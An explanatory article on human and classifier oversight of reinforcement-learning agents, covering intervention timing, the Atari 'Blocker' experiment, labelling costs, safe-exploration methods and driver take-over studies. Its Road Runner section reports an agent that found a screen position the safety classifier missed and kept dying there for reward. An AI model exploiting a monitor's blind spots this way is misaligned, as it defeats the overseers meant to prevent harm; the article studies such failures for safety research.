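# Limits of human intervention as a guard against catastrophic actions during agent learning

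## What it takes for a person to block a learning agent's action in time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, gets better at a task by acting and observing what happens. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over time it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a road or a company's computers.

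To find anything better than what has worked so far, a learning agent has to explore by trying actions that look worse than the best one it knows. One common but crude method, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random on some fraction of steps. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents with learning systems, that such methods do nothing to avoid danger. In an Atari game, the agent loses some points, but a robot helicopter that explores the same way may fly into the ground. They thought more sophisticated exploration could be even worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more damage than one that acts at random.

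### Why trial and error needs a first error

Many bad actions, such as a car driving too slowly, are merely sub-optimal and can be tolerated during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) call an action catastrophic if the person in charge would not accept it even once, even at the start of training, such as hitting a pedestrian. They give no formula for telling the two kinds of action apart and leave that to human judgement.

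An agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment cannot rule out catastrophes through trial and error alone. It learns that an action is catastrophic by taking that action, or a similar one, and receiving a bad reward. A heavy penalty makes a second catastrophe less likely but does not prevent the first.

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can always make up its losses later. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) drop that assumption. They describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions, one with unlimited upside and the other with unlimited downside. Nothing distinguishes the two in advance, so no algorithm can do better than guess. They also prove that an agent that always acts on the first round, whatever it faces, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations turn up often enough. The agent therefore has to learn of the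 danger from some source other than trying the action.

Engineers can sometimes guard against catastrophic actions in advance. For example, a helicopter's software can override the learner and climb whenever the ground gets too close. Amodei and colleagues noted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Training in simulation lets the agent make its early errors without hurting anyone, but Saunders and colleagues doubted that anyone can simulate people accurately enough, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. When designers can neither list the dangers nor simulate them, the remaining safeguard is a person who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions.

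### The intervention loop

The overseer is the person who watches the agent and may block or replace its actions. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme that works with any learning algorithm, because the overseer controls only the channel between agent and environment. The agent observes the current state and proposes an action. Before the action takes effect, the overseer sees the state and the proposal, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes a safe one. The environment then responds to whichever action reaches it. An intervention means blocking or replacing the agent's action, or taking over from the agent, before the harm occurs.

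Abel and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small grid of squares, where a goal square gives a reward of 1 and a lava pit carries a penalty of 200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer withholds the move, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and gives it a penalty at least as large as the lava's. The agent never enters the pit but learns about it much as if it had. It receives no sign that a person intervened. The penalty also reduces how often the overseer will have to block the agent again.

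A person can oversee an agent through approval, monitoring or review. Under approval, nothing happens until the person agrees. Under monitoring, the agent proceeds by default and the person can take over. Under review, the person reads the record afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's distinction between an approver, who is in the loop because the process produces no output without that person, and a monitor, who is on the loop, outside the normal chain of causes but able to override it. The difference matters most when the overseer is distracted, because the agent stops to wait for an approver but carries on under a monitor.

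Approval is the strongest and slowest of these arrangements, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and approvers start rubber-stamping when they face a high volume of requests. Its effectiveness also depends on what the approver sees. In an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan has no chance of catching a wrong argument in one of the low-level commands.

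When harm is permanent, reviewing an action afterward comes too late to count as intervention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats such review as a separate layer of oversight, which uses records gathered over days or weeks to try to prevent future harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes that when an agent's actions have irreversible effects, people have to judge those actions while the agent is running.

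### The time condition

Every danger leaves the overseer an intervention window, the time or number of steps between the first visible sign of danger and the last moment at which stepping in still prevents the harm. Within it the overseer has to notice the sign, decide what to do and do it:

detection time + decision time + action time < intervention window

Nuclear engineers make the same comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built it into its 2022 method for estimating how often plant operators fail, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*. The method treats the time a person requires and the time available as uncertain quantities, each with its own spread. It then combines two probabilities:

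P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

Here P<sub>c</sub> is the chance that the person errs despite having enough time, for instance by misreading the situation, and P<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the person needs more time than is available.

The spread of reaction times and of the windows for blocking an action matters as much as their averages. Suppose an overseer needs 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and windows last 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If both follow independent normal distributions, the time to spare averages 1 second with a standard deviation of 1 second, so the overseer is too late in about 16% of cases. A 2% chance of error even with ample time raises the total failure rate to about 18%.

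Researchers who study automated driving compare take-over time with the time budget. Take-over time runs from a warning or critical event to the person's first control input. The time budget runs from the take-over request to the point at which the automation can no longer cope. A take-over time shorter than the budget is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the car still needs time to stop after the driver first touches the brake.

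Sometimes a person must intervene before there is any visible sign of danger. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if a change of course just beforehand averts it. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, a paddle about to drift into a forbidden zone can still move away. But a player about to lose a point has often made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, so even the fastest reaction would come too late. To prevent the loss, the overseer would have needed enough skill at the game to recognise the mistake as it happened. Designers can also give the overseer more time to act. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a quadcopter explores only at a safe height, where a person has ample time to rescue it.

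Whether a person can block an action in time depends largely on whether the environment can pause. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stands still while the agent picks an action. Ramstedt and Pal, in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019), observed that this assumption suits board games but fits poorly wherever the state keeps changing, and that researchers often get round the problem by pausing their simulators. If the environment can pause, the overseer can take as long as necessary, but slowing it down to human speed may leave the agent learning too slowly to be of use.

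Some environments, such as traffic, keep changing while an agent decides what to do. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) models such settings as a clock that advances frame by frame. At each frame, the environment applies whatever action has arrived or, if none has, a fallback, which is typically to do nothing. A perfect action that arrives a moment late may be far worse than an adequate one on time. The paper is about agents that stop to plan, but an overseer's deliberation also uses up frames, and something has to control the machine in the meantime. Doing nothing is a poor fallback for a helicopter near the ground. Amodei and colleagues listed finding safe actions to take while waiting for the overseer among the key challenges of human oversight.

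### Catching every attempt

The same 2016 agenda includes the early statement of the whole problem, which is that an agent may need to take too many exploratory actions for human oversight to be practical, or take them too fast for people to judge. The time condition fails when actions come too fast. Having too many actions to oversee is a more serious problem than it sounds, because the overseer cannot accept even one catastrophe.

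If an overseer catches each dangerous attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of catching all n of them is p<sup>n</sup>. An overseer who catches 99% of dangerous attempts has about a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 attempts, and about a 4 in 100,000 chance of stopping all of 1,000. To have a 95% chance of stopping all of 100 attempts, the overseer could miss only about one attempt in 2,000 on average.

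But people's lapses are rarely independent. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, describe how one human failure changes the conditions for the next task. It may leave less time for that task or occupy the staff needed for it. People may also carry the same misunderstanding of the situation from one task to the next.

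The chance of a catastrophe depends on how an overseer's lapses cluster, as well as on the average catch rate. Suppose an overseer catches 99.9% of dangerous actions on nine shifts out of ten, and 90.9% on the tenth, when tired. The average is still 99%. With 100 dangerous attempts per shift, the chance that a given shift passes without a catastrophe is about 81%, compared with 37% if the overseer caught 99% on every shift. But the tired shift almost certainly contains at least one catastrophe, and on average contains about nine. A second overseer also helps less when both tend to miss the same actions. Two people who each catch 99% and err independently would together miss one dangerous action in 10,000, but if both read the same misleading display, the second adds very little.

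### Attention, labour and the classifier that takes over

The three limits on a human overseer are time, attention and labour. Limited attention shows up as out-of-the-loop performance, in which people who have been monitoring automation instead of doing the task are worse at detecting problems, understanding them and taking manual control. This also affects people who approve an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of today's software agents who face intermediate steps faster than they can meaningfully review them, and who stop paying close attention to the requests they keep approving.

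The most obvious requirement is labour. At one second per judgement, a person would need about 116 days without sleep to judge ten million actions, and agents can need more than that to learn. In their own research, Abel and colleagues used programs in place of live overseers because a real person would have had a huge amount of work and could have slowed training unacceptably.

The usual way to save that labour is to use an intervention classifier, a model that decides in the overseer's place whether a proposed action may go ahead. Engineers can train one on the overseer's past decisions, as Saunders and colleagues did with the "Blocker" in their Atari study. A classifier is fast and does not tire, but it makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate (false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless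 actions it blocks.

People, like classifiers, have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence of trouble until there is enough to justify intervening. An overseer who requires less evidence will miss less trouble but raise more false alarms. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% lets 10 dangerous actions through and blocks 999 harmless ones. If a lower threshold cuts the miss rate to 1% and raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, the classifier lets 1 dangerous action through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. An agent that is blocked too often may fail to learn its task, and blocking every action would eliminate misses but stop the learning altogether. If a person has to recheck the blocked actions,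 much of the labour saved by using a classifier returns.

Better knowledge of the environment eases the trade-off, and Abel and colleagues quantified by how much. In their rule, the overseer estimates the long-run value of every action with an error of at most β, and blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate. The rule never blocks the best action, because at worst the overseer rates it β too low and a rival β too high, a gap of 2β. An action that passes can be as much as 4β worse than the best, so the rule is guaranteed to block a catastrophic action only if it is more than 4β worse. An overseer who knows the environment less well has to let worse catastrophes through or start blocking good actions.

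A classifier's error rates also hold only for situations like those in its training data. The agent's own learning often causes distribution shift, a departure from those situations, because an agent that improves reaches new places. A worse problem arises if a harmful action slips past the classifier and earns a reward, because the agent then learns to repeat it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for inputs that fool the classifier. The agent's later attempts concentrate where the classifier is weakest, so p<sup>n</sup>, with p measured before the search began, overstates the protection.

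## Atari agents watched by a person, and the classifier trained to take over

Saunders and colleagues ran an experiment that shaped much of the later work on human intervention. They let agents learn three Atari games while a person blocked their worst actions, then trained a classifier on the person's decisions and had it take over. Because failures in a video game do no real harm, the researchers declared one outcome in each game catastrophic and asked whether an agent could learn to play well without ever causing it.

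In Pong, the catastrophe was defined as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at aliens from behind defensive barriers, the catastrophe was shooting the barriers. In Road Runner, where the player is a bird chased by a coyote, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

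### From the person to the Blocker

Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) builds on the loop that Abel and colleagues described. If the proposed action *a* would be catastrophic in state *s*, the overseer sends a safe action *a\** to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty *r\** in place of the reward. The software also stores every state-action pair, labelled by whether the overseer blocked it.

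The games keep moving, so another action has to replace a blocked one. In Pong the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the classifier never blocked the action it scored as least dangerous, so the agent always had at least one move left. Under that rule, a fatal action goes through if the classifier scores it as least dangerous.

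Two of the researchers, Saunders and Sastry, watched the agents. Each game started with a fresh agent and was slowed down so the person could look at every frame. This phase lasted 4.5 hours. In Pong, the person needed an average of 0.8 seconds per observation. Slowing the game removed most of the time pressure, so the experiment tests the human labour required and the classifier. It provides little evidence about whether people can react at real speed, which researchers have measured with drivers in simulators.

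Next, the researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker, a convolutional neural network (a type commonly used for images), to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it. The Blocker used larger images than the agents did, and in colour rather than grey. It gave each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocked any that scored above a threshold. To avoid misses, an engineer can start with a very low threshold and raise it only until the agent can learn the game. Saunders and colleagues found this simple method good enough.

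The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed, with nobody watching. It stayed in place permanently, even after the agent had become skilled.

Choosing the threshold on past examples gives limited assurance. The Pong training set contained about 120 catastrophic attempts. Even if the Blocker had caught 120 out of 120 in a fresh test, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence), which would give it about an 8% chance of stopping all of the next 100 attempts. A perfect training record is therefore reassuring only if the task is also easy, as it was in Pong, where the danger depends on little more than the height of the paddle.

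### Results in the three games

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well and caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, oversight failed by the researchers' own standard. It cut the death rate fiftyfold, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but at that rate an agent still dies about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

Blocking did not seem to hurt the agents' learning, even though replacing an agent's actions makes the game less predictable to the agent. Agents with a Blocker improved faster and reached better scores than agents that received penalties without being blocked.

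The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not in its training data. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all of these agents still mastered Pong. A laboratory that tries many agents on the same task can therefore pay for the human labels once.

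### Why penalties alone did not work

The researchers tested whether a large penalty could make blocking unnecessary once an agent had learned from it. They trained a comparison agent while a person blocked every catastrophe, then stopped the blocking and kept only the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total score an agent could reach, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. They couldn't use so large a penalty in Space Invaders because the algorithm they used for that game reduces every reward to +1 or −1. Catastrophes became much rarer, but the rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the games.

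One possible reason was chance. The Pong agent picked its actions at random, with probabilities set by its policy (the learned rule for choosing actions), so now and then it would pick a bad one. The other candidate was learning itself. To separate the two, the researchers took the agent guarded by the Blocker and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe under four conditions:

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning? | Catastrophic attempts per episode |
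|---|---|---|
| At random, following its policy's probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, following its policy's probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

When the agent kept learning but chose its actions without randomness, its rate of catastrophic actions was more than six times higher. Turning off learning alone cut the rate by three quarters, and turning off both learning and randomness cut it to zero. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten.

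The cause is catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of an old skill. Training adjusts a neural network to fit its recent experience. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes the zone, and later adjustments gradually erase what it learned there. Eventually it enters the zone again, takes the penalty and relearns. In a short 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues call this the "sisyphean curse" of reinforcement learning. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that an agent driving a car, if trained with penalties alone, would have to run people over again and again to remember that doing so is bad.

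The Blocker breaks the cycle because it has finished training and so cannot forget. The agent still forgets, but it is reminded by a blocked attempt instead of a catastrophe. Freezing the agent would also stop the attempts, at least in Pong, but it would end the agent's learning. The Blocker must therefore stay in place for as long as the agent is learning.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

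Learning agents are known to exploit a quirk in Road Runner. If the bird dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more points than it can on the unfamiliar second level. A human player would soon move on, but an agent can get stuck repeating the first level. Dying was the catastrophe that the Blocker had to prevent, but it also helped the agent earn more reward.

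In the first full attempt, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still preventing the usual trick, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to block it. In preliminary runs, agents had got past an earlier Blocker in other ways.

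The agent found this adversarial example (an input that fools a classifier) by trial and error, and did not need any concept of the Blocker to do so. Penalties discouraged the ways of dying that the Blocker caught, while extra points reinforced the ones it missed.

A change in the agent's behavior can drastically raise the Blocker's miss rate. Suppose one attempted death in 1,000 happens in the top corner, and the Blocker misses only those deaths. Its measured miss rate is 0.1%. Once the agent has learned to die only in that corner, the miss rate is 100%, even though the Blocker hasn't changed.

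An agent can learn to get past the Blocker only if the classifier misses some catastrophic actions and the agent is rewarded for them. Pong gave no reward for entering the forbidden zone, which may partly explain why its Blocker kept working. The test with an agent that had learned to prefer the zone in earlier training only partly addresses this concern, because it tested the Blocker against frequent attempts more than against a continuing reward for each miss.

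Saunders and colleagues repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and then retraining it. The death rate dropped from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 20. So large an improvement from so little work is encouraging, but the need for corrections is less so, because the overseers were the researchers themselves, working on a slowed-down game with a simple definition of danger. They found the mistakes by reviewing whole episodes and looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the person. The classifier can help expose the overseer's lapses, but only if someone goes back to check, and in Road Runner they went back after the agent had already died many times. It is an open question whether a longer run would have revealed another blind spot in the corrected Blocker.

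### What the labels cost

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophic attempts, and the overseer has to sit through a great many harmless actions to collect them. Saunders and colleagues put the overseer's total time, *C*, into a formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here *t* is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker. The product ρ × *N* is the total number of observations to label.

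In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N* was 120:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The value of ρ was low because a fresh agent keeps blundering into the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away most of the time, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game:

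0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days

That is 110 days without a break, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to collect the same 120 examples of the same simple rule. Each useful label takes longer to collect as the agent behaves better. The overseer still can't skip the labelling because the agent seems safe, since safe behaviour learned in one environment may not carry over to the next, and a learning agent can forget it.

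Saunders and colleagues put the minimum time a person needs at 0.1 seconds per observation. Even at that speed, labelling would take about two weeks of continuous work.

Other games would require more human labour. In Montezuma's Revenge, some rooms contain ledges from which a fall is fatal. If such a fall counts as a catastrophe, an agent of that period might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with ledges, and watching it do so would take a person at least a year. Even in Road Runner, the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the overseer had needed to watch until the agent reached the second level. In the 2020 interview, Saunders concluded that a full handover to the classifier may be impossible in many domains. If new kinds of situation keep turning up late in training, either the person has to watch throughout or something has to detect the new situation and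 call the person back.

Blocking an agent's actions can make labels slower to collect, as happened in Space Invaders. When the overseer stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent began staying to the left of it, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went near the other two barriers, so the overseer had no examples of shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. Choosing where the agent starts may not be possible on a road or in a company's live computer system.

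Even so, the Blocker saved a lot of work. By the 2018 account, a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in 4 hours, and watching all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. (Simple division gives 500 hours. The lower figure makes sense if the person only has to judge every fourth frame, which is how often that agent chose an action.)

### Only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent

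The researchers chose to use only locally avoidable catastrophes, which a change of course just beforehand can prevent. The overseer therefore needed no skill at the games, and the Blocker's job was easier because the current screen showed most of the information it needed. Saunders and colleagues noted that some catastrophes in driving are locally avoidable and others are not, and they expected their scheme to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

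*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested that expectation. In one simulated task, the agent had to steer a puck to a target without touching a barrier. Two versions of the task differed only in how hard the puck could brake. In the first, it could stop from full speed in a single step, and in the second it needed about 13. An adapted version of the 2017 scheme dealt with the danger in the first version but not reliably in the second, because the classifier reacted too late for the puck to brake. The scheme was also unreliable in three harder tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged walker.

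Some of that failure is due to the labels. To save effort, Xu and colleagues marked only the obstacle itself as unsafe, whereas a person who understood the puck's momentum might have started blocking earlier. Their remedy was to have the system predict the next several steps before each action, using a learned model of the environment. The classifier checks the predicted states for danger, and if it finds any, a planner chooses a different action. This brought catastrophes almost to zero in both puck tasks and reduced them in the harder ones.

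### Can better training data make the classifier cheaper?

Each remedy that Saunders and colleagues proposed changes some part of the labour formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers *N*. An overseer who explains what makes an action dangerous might also lower *N*, although each explanation takes time and so raises *t*. An agent that seeks out catastrophes while the person is on guard lowers ρ. Asking the person only when the agent nears danger or an unfamiliar situation would remove most of the need to watch, an idea that separate research on asking for help has developed. But whatever decides when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

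They also suggested more than one round of human oversight, so that the Blocker receives new examples as the agent's behaviour changes. Agents that learn faster reach dangerous situations sooner, which helps, but they also learn to avoid them sooner, which makes the examples scarce.

To collect many catastrophic examples, Xu and colleagues withheld the penalty for catastrophes during the labelling phase, so that the agent would not learn to avoid obstacles too quickly. They also started some episodes close to an obstacle. The judgements were easy, so a label took about 0.1 seconds, and the whole phase lasted 3 to 5 hours per task. Keeping the agent dangerous reduced the human time needed for labelling. This is acceptable in a simulation, but on a real machine each extra attempt at a catastrophic action is one the overseer might miss.

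The last proposal was to use model-based agents, which learn to predict the results of their actions. Such an agent might recognize that an action is catastrophic without trying it. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tested the related idea that a model-based agent would give the classifier better training data.

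They used two small worlds, a grid of 16 squares with a fire to avoid and Island Navigation, in which the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. Their agent first explored at random for 50 episodes to learn a predictive model. For another 150, it planned by trying random sequences of actions in the model and taking the first step of the best one. They then used its successful runs to start training a model-free agent, which learns from rewards without predicting consequences, and trained this agent for 1,000 more episodes. A person blocked dangerous actions for the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, before the classifier took over.

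For Island Navigation, Prakash and colleagues compared classifiers trained on a model-based agent's behaviour with ones trained on a model-free agent's, using four amounts of human-labelled data. Recall is the share of dangerous actions a classifier catches, so 96% recall means a 4% miss rate. The false-alarm rates below are approximations calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

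| Labelled steps | Model-based: accuracy | Recall | False alarms | Model-free: accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 100% | 44% | 57% | 98% | 81% |
| 750 | 85% | 92% | 22% | 55% | 100% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 21% | 78% | 96% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86% | 100% | 28% |

The model-based data made the classifiers more accurate, by 19 percentage points on average, because they raised fewer false alarms. Prakash and colleagues wrote that average recall was also higher with model-based data, but their own figures average 98.0% for the model-based classifiers and 98.5% for the model-free ones. With 750 labelled steps, the model-free classifier caught every dangerous action largely because it blocked nearly everything. The model-based data therefore produced classifiers that interfere less with learning, which is valuable, but the results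 don't show that they miss fewer dangerous actions.

The catastrophes during training are more troubling. The researchers used classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled steps, which had caught at least 96% of dangerous actions in the Island Navigation test. With such a classifier in place, the purely model-free agent still entered the water 157 times, only a sixth fewer than the 188 times without one. The combined agent still had 22 catastrophes, down from 100, even though the classifier trained on model-based data had missed no dangerous actions in its test. In the 16-square world, the classifier cut the model-free agent's catastrophes from 162 to 54 and the combined agent's from 49 to 7.

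The most likely explanation is distribution shift. Prakash and colleagues acknowledged that a classifier performs worst on states the agent has never encountered, and a test set drawn from early behaviour contains few of those. The number of attempts may also have grown, since an agent that survives one mistake can go on to make another. Either way, recall on held-out data did not reliably predict how many catastrophes would happen.

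These worlds are also very small. The simpler one has 16 squares and four possible moves, so a person could label all 64 combinations of position and action in a few minutes. The experiment shows that a model-based agent can learn from fewer labels, but not whether it could do so in an environment as varied as Road Runner.

### Attempts at zero since 2017

Some later researchers have reached zero catastrophes or come close in harder settings, usually by giving the system knowledge that the Atari agents lacked. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a three-dimensional world while avoiding dangers such as falling off the edge. Contractors first explored this world carefully for 160 hours, and a neural network learned to simulate it from their recordings. They spent another 10 hours rating clips from the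 simulation, which taught the agent what to seek and avoid before it acted in the world. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than with a standard agent. Most of the remaining events were the contractors' mistakes, and without those the count was close to zero.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a system that looks ahead in a learned model of the game and blocks actions that lead to danger. Its guarantees are probabilistic and still incomplete, unlike the strict guarantees of earlier methods.

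In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot on two tasks, with five runs of each, and it never hit a wall or pillar during training. Before each action, a filter simulated what would happen if the robot took it and then switched to a cautious fallback. The filter allowed the action only if the robot could still come to a safe stop. A second version of the filter relied on a learned estimate of danger, much as the Blocker did, and let some violations through. The successful version needed no human labels, but it needed a simulator and the knowledge that a stationary robot is safe.

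In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a real remote-controlled race car that chose 60 actions a second, too many for a person to approve one by one. The car stayed within its safety limit throughout learning. The method limits expected harm with high probability, so it does not rule out every failure. The car also started with a cautious driving policy from a simulator and could return to it whenever its own plan looked too risky.

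In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) consider continuous human oversight too burdensome and train the agent entirely inside a learned simulator, where accidents do no harm. But to make the simulator realistic, they recommend including recordings of past failures, or of controlled ones such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers.

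## Drivers asked to take back control in simulator experiments

The overseers in the Atari experiment could look at every frame because they had slowed the game down. Drivers cannot slow traffic down in the same way, so research on automated cars offers better measurements of how fast people intervene at full speed. Because the automation in these experiments does not learn and the researchers stage its failures, the results are evidence only about the overseer.

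SAE International, an engineering association, ranks automated driving by level. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary. Like the Atari overseers, the driver has to notice danger unaided. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film, and relies on the car to issue a take-over request when it meets a situation it can't handle.

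### From the warning to the brake pedal

In most take-over experiments, a volunteer practises in a driving simulator, hands control to the automation, and later has to take it back. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* describes one such procedure, in which participants learned that the automation would work on only part of the road. As the car neared the end of that part, they got mild sound and light signals and had 45 seconds to take over. If something unexpected happened, such as the loss of a sensor, they got a harsher alarm and had 8 seconds. Many experimenters also give the driver another task, such as texting, and then put a stationary vehicle in the lane ahead.

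Before the car changes course, the driver has to look at the road, put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, work out what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and act. These stages overlap. Pipkorn (2022) found in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that their order and timing varied between drivers.

Researchers can time the stages separately, using cameras to track the eyes and hands and sensors on the wheel and pedals. Take-over time ends at the first control input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, prefer this definition to one that ends when the hands reach the wheel. Getting the hands ready takes about the same time in every situation, perhaps because it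 is largely a reflex, and a driver can be holding the wheel without knowing what to do.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, about five times as many as any earlier review. The studies came from 119 papers and other records, some describing more than one experiment, selected from 299 that looked relevant. Drivers had to start with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and take over by steering, braking or pressing a button. Each study also had to provide a mean or median time from the request or critical event to the driver's intervention. The researchers excluded experiments in which drivers could see the obstacle before the request came, because they couldn't tell which one a driver had responded to.

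These studies supplied 520 average take-over times from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest group took over about a third of the way through a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of groups within the same study to isolate the effect of each condition. Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

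| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Surrounding traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
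| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In a statistical model that adjusted for several conditions, a handheld device added about 0.6 seconds, less than half the figure in the table. Leaving out the sound added about 0.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues still recommended that drivers not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

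Urgency had a large effect in every analysis. Take-over time averaged 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or one was at least 15 seconds away, and 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or drivers were told to react as fast as possible. Drivers who have more time use more of it, for instance to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Take-over time therefore depends on how urgent drivers think the situation is as well as how fast they can move. This may be why the researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests.

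Because urgency affects how quickly drivers take over, it is risky to apply a take-over time measured in one situation to another. A car maker that measured a take-over time of 2 seconds in an emergency could not assume that drivers would respond as fast to a danger that looked less urgent.

### The slow drivers behind the average

Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on the few drivers who take far longer than average. An average of 2.7 seconds therefore doesn't show that a budget of 7 seconds, a common choice in experiments, gives every driver enough time. They also found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean take-over time and its standard deviation. Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the differences between drivers, so the slowest drivers are delayed by more than the average driver is.

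The 520 averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between groups. Liang and colleagues list three experiments in which the standard deviation among individual drivers ranged from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses.

To see what such a tail can do, assume that take-over times follow a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve on which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed) with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3. Half of the drivers then respond within about 2.4 seconds, but some take much longer:

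| Time since the request | Share of drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 32% |
| 5 s | 5.7% |
| 7 s | 1% |
| 10 s | 0.1% |

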